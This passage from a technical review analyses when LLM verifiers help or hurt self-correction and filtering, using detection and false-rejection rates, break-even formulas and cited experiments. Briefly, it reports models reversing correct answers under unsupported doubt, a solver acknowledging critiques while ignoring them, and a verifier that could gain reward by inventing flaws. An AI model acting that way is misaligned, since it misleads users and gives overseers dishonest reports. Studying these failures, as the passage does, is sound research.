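$$\frac{r}{r+d} = \frac{Ds}{Ds+F}.$$

The $o$ cancels, so ignoring false and justified rejections at the same rate makes the gain or loss smaller but can't turn a loss into a gain. With the self-review figures ($D$ = 85%, $F$ = 35%, $s$ = 28%), the break-even would be about 41%, and Gemini, starting at 52%, would have lost accuracy. Self-review improved accuracy only because Gemini ignored false rejections more often than justified ones.

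These are small numbers from one generator, one round of revision and one set of problems. With zero damage among 52 correct answers, the true damage rate could still be as high as about 5.6%, which would put the break-even accuracy with gpt-oss-20b at about 82%. The reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, because a provider limited text volume. A reviewer might therefore reject a sound solution because its early steps are missing, or miss an error in the part that was cut. Even with shortened solutions, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, so its detection and false rejection rates may both be too low. The Llama result also depends on the prompt. Llama returned mostly empty text when given the full solutions, but wrote fluent endorsements of nearly all the shortened ones.

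### What makes a generator obey

How a system delivers the critique has a large effect. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compares two designs on 4,181 olympiad-level problems, with gpt-oss-120b in every role. In the first, a reviewer sends its critique to a separate solver as advice. In the second, three copies of the model discuss a shared answer and must all approve it before submitting it.

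| | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Falsely flagged correct answers that changed | 8% | 29% |
| Correct on first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |

Shared discussion made the system more likely to follow critiques, both good and bad. It still scored higher, although its warnings were less reliable. A single model got only 57.4% of these problems right on its first submission, so there were many wrong answers to repair. Following critiques as readily would be riskier for a generator that is nearly always right. The two designs also differ in cost and in who approves the answer, so the greater tendency to follow critiques may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

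Telling the solver to take critiques seriously did not help. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues required it to acknowledge each critique, the share of useful critiques that changed the next answer fell from 33.6% to 17.5%. The solver could follow the instruction by acknowledging a critique and then keeping its answer. Placing the critique directly in the solver's working text raised final accuracy after retries from the original design's 85.2% to 86.3%. But useful critiques changed the answer only 22.7% of the time, so the accuracy gain can't be explained simply by the solver following critiques more often.

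An unsupported objection can also overturn a correct answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" and reversed 13% to 27.5% of their correct judgments when the user asserted something false. A verifier that rejects a correct answer puts the generator in much the same position, and it often gives a detailed argument for the rejection.

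*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of its 20 correct answers (20%) when asked "Are you sure?", while some weaker models abandoned none. Critiques of the reasoning, which did not say that the answer was wrong, caused few such reversals. The paper proposes that stronger models are more vulnerable to doubt expressed without a reason, but 20 correct answers per model are too few to establish a trend.

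### Why a caught error often stays wrong

Even a correct rejection doesn't give the generator the right answer. To isolate the revision step, Tao and colleagues accurately told each model whether its first answer to each of the four-option questions was correct, then asked it to reconsider without revealing the right option. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed at random among the other three would fix 33.3% of its errors.

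DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% of the answers it was told were wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B fixed only about 17%, half of what guessing would achieve. To do worse than guessing, a model must either repeat the rejected answer or choose other wrong options more often than chance. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may well do better, but the result shows that detecting an error and correcting it are separate abilities.

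With the perfect verdict, the models also kept between 97% and 99.9% of the answers they were told were correct. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 77.6%. It gained about 4.3 points by repairing wrong answers and lost about 1.7 by changing answers after being told they were right. A system can avoid that loss by not asking for a revision when the verifier accepts.

An earlier view was that detecting mistakes was the main obstacle. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked models to find the first mistake in step-by-step solutions to simple tasks such as sorting words. The best model, GPT-4, answered correctly about 53% of the time. They then gave Google's PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake in its own solutions and had it rewrite that step and continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending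 on the task, and made 0% to 11% of the right ones wrong.

That worked better than rewriting a random step, but more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, even when the model was given the error's exact location. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculated that their method would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower a starting accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. The estimates of how often correct answers became wrong are rough, because one task had 88 correct solutions and the others had at most 45 each.

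A rejection can also put a correct answer at risk when the verifier is right that a step is faulty. Tyen and colleagues rewrote a solution only if it contained a mistake, so every correct answer that PaLM 2 broke had been right despite faulty reasoning, perhaps because two errors cancelled or the mistake didn't matter.

A hint that gives the wrong location for an error can be worse than no hint. In Li's experiments, models generated their own hints about where their errors were. With these hints, GPT-3.5 fixed 15.5% of its errors, compared with 26.8% without them, and a Claude model fixed 12.8%, compared with 29.1%. The hints may have pointed to the wrong step or made the models stick more closely to their original reasoning. The Claude model had detected only 10.1% of its errors, so without hints it must have fixed many that it hadn't detected. This can happen when a system asks for a revision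 regardless of the verdict, so a low detection rate doesn't always mean a low repair rate.

Rejections work best when they supply the missing information. When the database check of Polat and colleagues found an error, it gave the model the reference value, and the models fixed between 80% and 97% of the flagged errors. A second detector flagged answers that varied when the model answered several times, but it didn't provide a reference value. It raised the detection rate for formation energies (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms) from 19% to about 95%, yet accuracy didn't improve, because a model that never learned a value can't recover it by trying again. Only 46% of the regenerated answers were correct, and not all of the answers they replaced were wrong. The detector also flagged many correct answers, including 94% of the correct ones from Claude Sonnet 5.

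But the same readiness to accept a reference value is dangerous when the reference is unsuitable. Polat and colleagues' database held calculated values for band gaps, an electronic property of materials, while the models had given experimental values, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts higher. A simple comparison with the database flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct.

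A solver may still fail to correct its answer when the feedback is good. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 mini wrote critiques with access to the right answer, and often a full worked solution, but the solver did not see the answer. The solvers, several Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had up to ten attempts. Their accuracy rose quickly over the first few attempts, then levelled off below what the feedback should have allowed. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, the gap was 15 to 25 points. Most of the strongest solver's remaining errors came from failing to use clear, accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong.

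Detailed feedback still worked far better than a bare verdict. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on AIME was 26.7 points higher with GPT-4.1 mini's critiques than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But Jiang and colleagues sent back only wrong answers, so their experiment doesn't measure how much damage equally persuasive critiques would do to right ones.

### When one wrong answer replaces another

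In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade measured how often a changed answer ends up wrong. They tested five models on mathematics and science questions, using self-correction and debates in which three agents revise their answers over five rounds. They counted every changed answer as a detection, although a model may change its answer by chance or while redoing the calculation. In the 14 combinations of model, task and method they analysed, between 53% and 94% of changes ended in a wrong answer. For self-correction alone, the range was 65% to 89%.

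Extra agents or rounds can raise expected accuracy even when most changes end wrong, contrary to what they conclude. Replacing one wrong answer with another wastes time and computing power, but it can't lower accuracy. A system that changed only wrong answers and failed nine times out of ten would still gain one right answer for every ten changes. In Tanveer's experiment, half of the changes after gpt-oss-20b's reviews ended wrong, yet accuracy rose by 12 points.

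Nilayam and colleagues also found that, for GPT-4.1 on AIME problems, 84% of the changes made during debate ended in a wrong answer, but accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. They suggest that majority voting among the agents produced part of this gain.

Even when changed answers usually end up wrong, accuracy falls only if enough of them were right to begin with. Nilayam and colleagues say this is rare, and that less than 2% of changed answers were originally correct. Their accuracy figures are inconsistent with this. In debate on GM8K's grade-school math problems, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 42% to 33%. It made 426 changes, of which about 27 ended in a right answer. If fewer than 2% of the changes had replaced correct answers, at most eight correct answers would have been lost, and the agents' individual answers would have become more accurate.

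Voting might complicate the debate totals, but the self-correction runs have no vote, so we can use their totals to calculate how many correct answers became wrong. That number equals the number of changes that ended in a correct answer plus the net loss of correct answers. The figures below pool three runs on the same questions, with totals inferred from the published rates.

| | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | GPT-4.1, GPQA Diamond |
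|---|---|---|
| Answers in total | about 300 | about 582 |
| Changes | 159 | 126 |
| – ended right | 18 | 43 |
| – ended wrong | 141 | 83 |
| Change in accuracy | −10 points | −2.02 points |
| Net loss of correct answers | 30 | 12 |
| Implied number of correct answers broken | 48 | 55 |
| – as a share of changes | 30% | 44% |

For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, about two thirds of the changes that ended in a wrong answer had therefore started from a right one. Some of the loss could come from unreadable answers, which Nilayam and colleagues don't count as changes. But they kept these below 6% of answers, and even if every one had been a correct answer lost to formatting, correct answers would still make up well over 10% of the changes in both runs.

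Newer models also break correct answers often enough to matter. When Polat and colleagues asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to critique their own formation-energy answers without any database, the models fixed 35 answers and broke 55. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judge whether a recommendation still holds despite errors in the simulator behind it. After a review step, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and spoiled 10, while the related GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and spoiled 15. Because the only choices are to keep or drop the recommendation, every change either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a correct one.

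### Correction in a cardiology system

Longer answers contain many claims, so a revision can fix one part and spoil another. *Seq@K* (2026) tested models on tasks with several requirements and found revisions that followed all the feedback but broke a requirement the previous attempt had met. One remedy is to check each claim separately and rewrite only those that fail.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) studied a system in which GPT-5.4 answers a question about heart disease from memory. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini splits the answer into claims and compares each claim with passages from European treatment guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrites the refuted claims, and the process repeats up to three times. The researchers ran 160 questions three times with each of four methods for retrieving the passages,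 which gave 1,920 final answers.

The verifier refuted 606 claims on the first pass. A manual audit found that 284 of them (47%) were real errors and 235 were consistent with the guidelines. The other 87 matched a different source or another version of the guidelines. Many refutations concerned the same claim in different runs, so they were grouped before the audit traced what happened to each claim.

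| What happened to the claim | Real errors (59) | Correct claims wrongly refuted (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened to a more cautious claim | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong by rewriting | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the refutation | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted when the rounds ran out | 6 | 8 |
| Different results in different runs | 2 | 5 |

GPT-5.4 left only 12 of the 75 wrongly refuted claims unchanged, so it followed the verifier much more often than Gemini did in Tanveer's experiment. Still, only 15 of the claims became wrong. Unlike a numerical answer, a sentence can change and remain true, so revising a claim after a false rejection doesn't necessarily make it false. The revision can make the claim less useful, though, as with the 17 claims that GPT-5.4 weakened until the verifier no longer rejected them.

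The system cut the number of known errors from 284 among the refuted claims to 49 in the final answers. Those 49 errors appeared in 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%). Of the 49, 26 were original errors that the system had failed to fix, 17 (35%) came from correction itself, 3 were outdated claims, and 3 were new errors of other kinds.

The gain was possible even though fewer than half of the refutations were justified, because the verifier wrongly refuted few of the correct claims. It accepted 14,274 claims, so the 235 false refutations were about 1.7% of the correct ones. If rewriting made a fifth of those 235 claims wrong, as it did in the grouped audit, it damaged roughly 0.3% of the correct claims. At that rate, correction can raise accuracy even when about 95% of the claims are correct to begin with. The rewriter also had the verifier's evidence to work from, not just a verdict.

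These totals leave out errors that the verifier accepted. A physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, and from that sample Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 claims (uncertainty range 95 to 963). That is probably more errors than the verifier caught. The share of final answers with an error is therefore likely to be well above 1.7%, and correction probably caused much less than 35% of all the errors that remained. Correction may also have introduced more than 17 errors, because that count includes only new errors that the verifier was still refuting at the end.

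## Is a strict or a lenient verifier safer?

The cardiology system gained from correction mainly because its verifier rejected so few correct claims. Making a verifier more lenient is one way to reduce false rejections, but it also lets more errors through. Whether this improves final answers depends mostly on how many first answers are right and what happens to an answer the verifier keeps rejecting.

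### Strictness and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on perception, separates how strict a judge is from how well it tells two things apart. Imagine that the verifier gives every answer a suspicion score and rejects those above a threshold. Wrong answers score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the detection rate $D$ and the false rejection rate $F$ give both quantities:

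$$d' = z(D) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(D) + z(F)\,].$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(50\%)$ is 0 and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. The verifier is strict when $c$ is negative and lenient when $c$ is positive.

In the invented example below, the generator fixes 40% of the wrong answers it gets back and makes 20% of the right ones wrong. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for generators that start at 90% and 50% accuracy.

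| Verifier | $d'$ | $c$ | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Start at 90% | Start at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.5 | −0.5 | 89% | 40% | −3.6 | +13.9 |
| Neutral | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% | −1.0 | +13.2 |
| Lenient | 1.5 | +0.75 | 50% | 7% | +0.8 | +9.3 |
| Very lenient | 1.5 | +1.5 | 23% | 1% | +0.7 | +4.4 |
| More discriminating | 2.5 | 0 | 89% | 11% | +1.7 | +16.8 |

The top four rows are the same verifier with different thresholds. Each more lenient threshold lowers the false rejection rate but raises the false acceptance rate. The strict setting is the worst of the four for the generator that starts at 90% and the best for the one that starts at 50%. The verifier in the last row is better at separating right from wrong answers, so it catches as many errors as the strict one with about a quarter of the false rejections.

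A single accuracy score does not show whether a verifier is strict or lenient. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a related decision, whether a model should act at all, for instance by calling a tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy (65% and 64%), but one rarely called the tool and the other called it most of the time. When the researchers shifted the criterion of several models towards acting, sensitivity did not change significantly, but accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready. They also found that one release of Mistral-Small-24B was biased towards acting and another against it, which suggests that updating a verifier could reverse its bias.

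The material a verifier reads can also move the threshold. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation either met all the user's criteria or broke exactly one, in which case a visible review always exposed the violation. The researchers then attached increasingly detailed accounts of the checks the recommending assistant claimed to have made.

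Such accounts did not make the verifiers gullible, as the detection rate stayed above 99%, but the false rejection rate rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Estimated $d'$ did not fall (2.4 without an account, 2.7 with the most detailed), while $c$ moved from −0.94 to −1.58. Estimates of $d'$ are imprecise when detection is almost perfect. The effect varied widely between verifiers. Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two Claude Opus models changed much less. When the accounts were most detailed, labelling each review with the restaurant it described cut false rejections by up to 32 points.

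Chen and colleagues also calculated that, when half of the recommendations are correct, the extra strictness is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. In a set of 1,000, the detailed accounts prevented about 7 missed errors and caused 105 more false rejections. With the same rates and 90% of recommendations correct, a missed error would have to do about 135 times as much harm.

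### One verdict or nine

Samanta and colleagues varied strictness within a complete correction system. They tested eight open-weight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on six benchmarks covering competition mathematics, word problems, common sense and graduate-level science. In their method, Thought-ICS, a model writes its reasoning one step at a time and then judges its own answer. If it rejects the answer, it looks for the first faulty step, discards that step and everything after it, writes a new continuation and judges the new answer.

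Correction worked well when an answer key supplied the verdicts, raising accuracy by 20–40%. Writing in separate steps helped the models find their errors. Judged by where three stronger models placed the first error, 60–80% of restarts kept only sound steps, compared with 30–45% when the reasoning was one continuous text. A restart from sound steps was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer as one that kept a mistake.

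Problems appeared when the models had to supply the verdicts themselves. Samanta and colleagues compared using a single verdict with three rules based on nine verdicts, which rejected an answer if any, a majority or all of the verdicts were negative. The last two columns below are calculated from their damage and repair rates.

| Reject if | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Damage rate | Repair rate | Break-even accuracy | Change from a 60% start (points) |
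|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of nine rejects | 94.6% | 69.1% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27.5% | −9.6 |
| Majority of nine rejects | 70.2% | 30.1% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33.2% | −5.1 |
| Single verdict rejects | 68.3% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36.3% | −4.1 |
| All nine reject | 34.7% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 36.8% | −2.2 |

Going from the strictest rule to the most lenient cut the damage rate by almost three quarters. But it also cut the repair rate by more than half, so the break-even accuracy only rose from about 27% to 37%. A model that starts at 60% loses accuracy under all four rules, but loses less under more lenient ones.

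The voting rules mostly moved the threshold. Applying the formulas above to the averaged rates gives a $c$ of −1.05 for the strictest rule and +1.00 for the most lenient, while $d'$ stays between 0.9 and 1.2.

It is a little surprising that the break-even moved so little. Under the strictest rule the detection rate was only 1.4 times the false rejection rate, and under the most lenient it was 6.4 times. If the generator had responded to every rejection in the same way, the break-even would have risen much more. The repair rate did stay at about a tenth of the detection rate under every rule. The damage rate, however, went from about a third of the false rejection rate to slightly more than all of it. (It can exceed it because the verdict rates are averages over rounds, while damage accumulates over the whole process.)

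A plausible explanation is that leniency removes the least harmful false rejections first. If only one of nine verdicts rejects a right answer, the model would probably reach that answer again on a second attempt, but it is more likely to reach a different one if all nine reject it.

### Later rounds and the return to the first answer

Over successive rounds, the models' detection rate rose while the share of correct answers they left alone fell sharply. This can happen even if the verifier never changes, because the answers it accepts aren't checked again. Suppose there are 100 correct answers. The verifier rejects 10% of the 80 that it usually recognises as correct and 90% of the 20 that it usually misses, so the first check rejects 26. If the generator gives the same 26 answers again, the second check rejects 17 of them. The false rejection rate rises from 26% to 65% because most of the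 remaining answers are ones the verifier usually misses.

The effect is probably larger because Samanta and colleagues grouped problems by the round in which the process ended. A problem that lasted many rounds must have had many rejections.

The damage depended heavily on how a run ended. Runs stopped when the model accepted its answer, when it rejected the answer but found no faulty step, or when it reached the limit on rounds.

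| How the run ended | Right first answers broken | Wrong first answers fixed | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepted the answer | 2.5% | 6.4% | 72% |
| Model rejected it but found no faulty step | 51.3% | 2.0% | 4% |
| Limit on rounds reached | 77.4% | 5.4% | 7% |

When a model rejects an answer but cannot say where the error is, the rejection is often false, since a correct solution has no error to find. If this happens in the first round, the system keeps the first answer. The broken answers in the middle row must therefore have gone wrong in an earlier round, when the model claimed to have found an error. Runs that reach the limit are worse still, because the system returns the latest attempt even though the model has not accepted any attempt.

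Samanta and colleagues therefore changed the system to return a revised answer only if the model accepts it, and the first answer in the other two cases. This gives up the repairs in the lower rows (2.0% and 5.4%) but prevents all of the damage there. With this fallback, correction raised average accuracy at nearly every round. It also did better than two established self-correction methods, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, on every model except the smallest. Samanta and colleagues chose the rule after seeing which endings did the damage, so the measured gain may be too large, but break rates of 51% and 77% leave little doubt that the fallback helps.

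The fallback makes a strict verifier much less dangerous. A right answer that the verifier keeps rejecting would otherwise very likely be lost, but with the fallback it is lost only if the generator produces a wrong replacement that the verifier accepts. A stricter verifier accepts fewer wrong replacements.

### Moving the threshold on purpose and by accident

Prompts can change a verifier's strictness, as Liu and Meng's verify-first prompt may have done and as results on BoolQ will show. Researchers can also change strictness from inside the model. A model's *hidden state* is the list of numbers it computes at each point in the text. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, studied verifiers that check a solution step by step, one paragraph per step. They suspected that the hidden state at the break before a paragraph already carries a tendency to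 accept or reject the next step.

To test this, they had a verifier check the same flawed solutions 16 times each and kept those where it sometimes caught the error and sometimes accepted the whole solution. They averaged the hidden states just before it caught an error, subtracted the average just before it missed one, and added the difference to the hidden state at every paragraph break in new checks. At the best setting, this made Qwen3-8B accept 33% fewer flawed solutions. A vector built the same way from correct solutions cut false rejections by 56%. The written checks also changed, so that a verifier that had repeated a faulty sum now recalculated it.

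Each vector improved one error rate and worsened the other when applied to every solution. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues then trained a small classifier to estimate from the hidden states whether a solution was correct. Their method, VerifySteer, pushes the verifier towards strictness when the solution looks wrong and towards leniency when it looks right. With this method, FARE-20B, a model already trained for verification, accepted 81.0% of correct competition solutions, up from 76.2%, and found the right error in 37.3% of flawed ones, up from 28.5%. It became better at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, probably because the classifier, which was trained on labelled solutions, adds information that the verdict alone had not used. Gains were smaller elsewhere. On two of four sets of problems, Qwen3-8B caught more errors but accepted slightly fewer correct solutions.

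The threshold can also shift unintentionally. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), three open-weight models checked mathematical solutions that people had confirmed as correct. In some runs, the context included a completed exchange in which the model had audited and repaired a solution to a different problem. Compared with an equally long exchange about something else, the audit-repair exchange lowered the false rejection rate by 2.8 to 11.5 points in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording.

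The criterion became more lenient in all 15 combinations, and the change remained significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. No change in $d'$ remained significant, although the experiment could only detect a $d'$ effect about twice as large. Detection fell a little. For Ministral-3-14B, for example, the detection rate fell from 96.9% to 95.7%, while the false rejection rate fell by 6.5 points from a very high 69.1%. One author read 50 of that model's original false rejections and judged 41 simply wrong, so leniency was an improvement in this case.

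That benefit may not carry over to better verifiers. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri let the two Qwen models reason before answering, false rejection rates started at about 6% instead of 19% and 23%. The earlier exchange still made the models more lenient, but the average of their two success rates no longer improved. The exchange raised false rejections by 1.6 points in Gemma-4-31B, which they had excluded because instructions to be strict or lenient barely affected it. A verifier measured with an empty context may therefore have a different false rejection rate when it checks a long queue of answers in one conversation.

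### Requiring many passes

A strict verifier makes sense when a wrong answer would be a serious problem and the system can easily try again. Mathematical proofs are a good example, because a proof with a gap is worth little and a system can keep working on it for hours.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes such a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model writes a proof and tries to improve it. The same model, with a different prompt, then acts as verifier and lists every critical error and every gap in the justification. An optional review deletes mistaken objections, the model revises the proof, and the verifier checks it again. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five separate checks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, it solved five of the six problems from 2025. Without it,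 the three models scored between 21% and 38%, even when each model chose the best of its 32 attempts.

Suppose a verifier misses 30% of flawed proofs, rejects 10% of sound ones, and checks each proof five times. If the checks were independent, only 0.2% of flawed proofs would pass all five, along with 59% of sound proofs. But repeated checks by one model are not independent. The "any of nine" rule of Samanta and colleagues also accepts an answer only if it passes all nine checks. Based on their single-verdict rates, independent checks would have passed about 0.003% of wrong answers, but 5.4% passed. Repeating a check catches errors that the verifier misses occasionally, but not those it misses consistently.

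That same rule did the most damage in their experiment, but a very similar one works for olympiad proofs, partly because most of the first proofs are poor and revising them risks little. Like the claims in the cardiology system, a proof can also change without becoming wrong, for instance when the model answers a mistaken objection by explaining a sound step more fully. The olympiad system can also report failure instead of returning its last attempt. Huang and Yang did not measure their verifier's error rates or test the five-pass rule separately, and running the whole procedure repeatedly gives the models much more computation. Their result shows that strict acceptance can be part of a successful system, but not how much of the success it explains.

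*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a pool of proofs, checks each one 64 times, and continues for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes every check. It solved five of six olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. This rule works only if the verifier hardly ever rejects a sound proof. If the checks were independent, a 1% false rejection rate would stop almost half of sound proofs from passing all 64, and a 5% rate would stop 96%. The verifier could also earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw, so Shao and colleagues trained another model to judge whether its objections were real and made the reward depend on that judgement.

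In a loop, a lenient verifier can do harm by accepting a wrong answer, which ends the repair too early. This happened in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, a 2026 case study of models that edit code for drawings. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a similar problem with questions about medical images, where average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds of feedback. Accepting a wrong first answer can't lower accuracy by itself, so some right answers must also have been changed to wrong ones. A lenient verifier can then make that loss permanent by accepting the wrong replacement.

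The harm from strictness also depends on whether the verifier's objections are correct. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that rejects a proof if any of several checks finds a flaw. The checks start with the whole proof and then examine smaller and smaller parts. With GPT-5-mini as verifier, this raised the detection rate on 300 olympiad solutions from about 68% to 84%, but also raised the false rejection rate from 8% to 14%. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote and checked its own proofs, its score on the 2025 olympiad rose from 13 to 22 points out of 42, using nearly eight times the computation. On another set of problems, accuracy rose overall, but some correct solutions got worse during revision.

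Huang, Tang and colleagues read a sample of the apparent false rejections. Of 20 by GPT-5, nine identified critical errors that the human graders had missed, nine concerned minor slips and two were nonsense. Of 20 by the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense. The measured false rejection rate therefore overstates the harm of being strict for the stronger model. A generator that followed the smaller model's objections would mostly be fixing errors that did not exist.

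## Can a verifier do harm when it only filters or chooses among answers?

A verifier that only filters or ranks answers, and never revises them, can still leave a system with fewer right answers than the generator alone. A filter throws away some right answers, and a ranking can put a wrong answer first, which the system then returns.

### How accurate are the accepted answers?

Let $T$ be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, which is one minus the false rejection rate $F$, and let $A$ be the false acceptance rate. A share $pT$ of all answers is correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)A$ is wrong and accepted. Together they make up the acceptance rate, $s = pT + (1-p)A$, so the acceptance precision is

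$$\frac{pT}{s} = \frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)A}.$$

Subtracting the starting accuracy gives the gain from filtering:

$$\frac{pT}{s} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(T-A)}{s}.$$

For a single problem, filtering therefore raises accuracy among the accepted answers exactly when the verifier is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) reach an equivalent result for systems that resample until the verifier accepts an answer. They call $T-A$ Youden's index, its name in medical testing.

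This condition is very different from the one for revision. The strict verifier in the opening example lowered accuracy when its rejections triggered revisions, but 93% of the answers it accepted (70 of 75) were right. The lenient verifier raised accuracy through revision, but only 84% of the answers it accepted were right.

Some verifiers fail even the filtering condition. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tests reward models, which are trained to score answers, on 414 graduate-level science questions that Llama-3.1-8B seldom got right. With its threshold set to accept 5% of wrong answers, one reward model accepted only 3% of right ones. About 9% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 12% of all answers.

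### Tanveer's reviewers as filters

The counts from Tanveer's experiment with 100 olympiad problems show how the same verdicts would work as a filter.

| Filter | Answers accepted | Correct among them | Acceptance precision | Correct answers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52 | 52% | 0 |
| Self-review | 41 | 34 | 83% | 18 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72 | 51 | 71% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 52 | 53% | 0 |

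Using self-review to trigger revision gave a lower final accuracy than using gpt-oss-20b (58% against 64%), but self-review is the more precise filter. It let through only 7 of the 48 wrong answers, while gpt-oss-20b let through 21. However, it also rejects about a third of the correct answers and leaves 59 problems without an answer. It would suit a system that can pass unanswered problems to a person, but not one that needs as many right answers as possible from a single attempt.

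With so few answers, the 12-point difference in precision could be due to chance. The comparison is also uncertain because the 72 acceptances that Tanveer recorded for gpt-oss-20b include its 16 unreadable reviews. Without them, it accepted 56 answers, of which between 35 and 51 were correct, so its precision on the reviews it completed was between 62.5% and 91%.

### When problems differ in difficulty

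A precision of 83% across many problems doesn't mean that a system would reach 83% accuracy by retrying each problem until self-review accepted an answer, because most of the accepted answers may have been to easy problems.

In an extreme case, a verifier recognises easy problems but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 90% of all answers to easy problems and 10% of all answers to hard ones, and the generator gives 100 answers of each kind:

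| Problems | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Hard | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 10% |
| Together | 82 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 82% |

Across the easy and hard problems together, the verifier raises precision from 50% to 82%. The system keeps that gain if it gives no answer after a rejection. But if it retries until the verifier accepts an answer, it will be right on 90% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, which is 50% overall and no better than without the verifier.

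Pooling results from easy and hard problems can also make a helpful verifier look harmful. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of correct and 20% of wrong answers to easy problems, and 90% of correct and 80% of wrong answers to hard ones. It slightly improves precision on each kind, but pooled precision falls from 50% to 33% because most of the accepted answers come from hard problems.

Real verifiers show milder versions of this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses an LLM that scores code patches for real software issues. The LLM scored a correct patch above a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different issues, but only 75% of the time when both came from the same issue, as they would when a system chooses a patch for that issue.

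The difference matters more when someone uses pooled rates to plan a system. On GPQA, the same set of graduate-level questions, Iyengar predicted the benefit of taking nine judge verdicts per candidate instead of one, with 16 candidates per question. The prediction from pooled rates was a gain of 7.3 points, but the actual gain was 3.3. A prediction that kept each question's own candidates and verdicts together was within 0.2 points of the actual gain.

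### What a false rejection costs

If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer and the system can retry forever, false rejections only slow the system down. The average number of attempts is $1/s$, so halving $T$ doubles it. Stroebl and colleagues make this argument about proof checkers, but it fails if the checker rejects every correct solution to a problem.

A verifier that filters answers needs a false acceptance rate close to zero, especially if it rejects many correct answers. Suppose half of the answers are correct and the verifier accepts 5% of the wrong ones. If it accepts 90% of the correct answers, about 95% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it accepts only 10% of them, that share drops to about 67%. Each time the verifier rejects a correct answer, the system tries again, and the new answer may be wrong and still pass.

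Most systems also limit the number of attempts. For a system that draws $N$ candidates and returns a random one of those accepted, Iyengar derived the probability of success on a single problem:

$$\frac{pT}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

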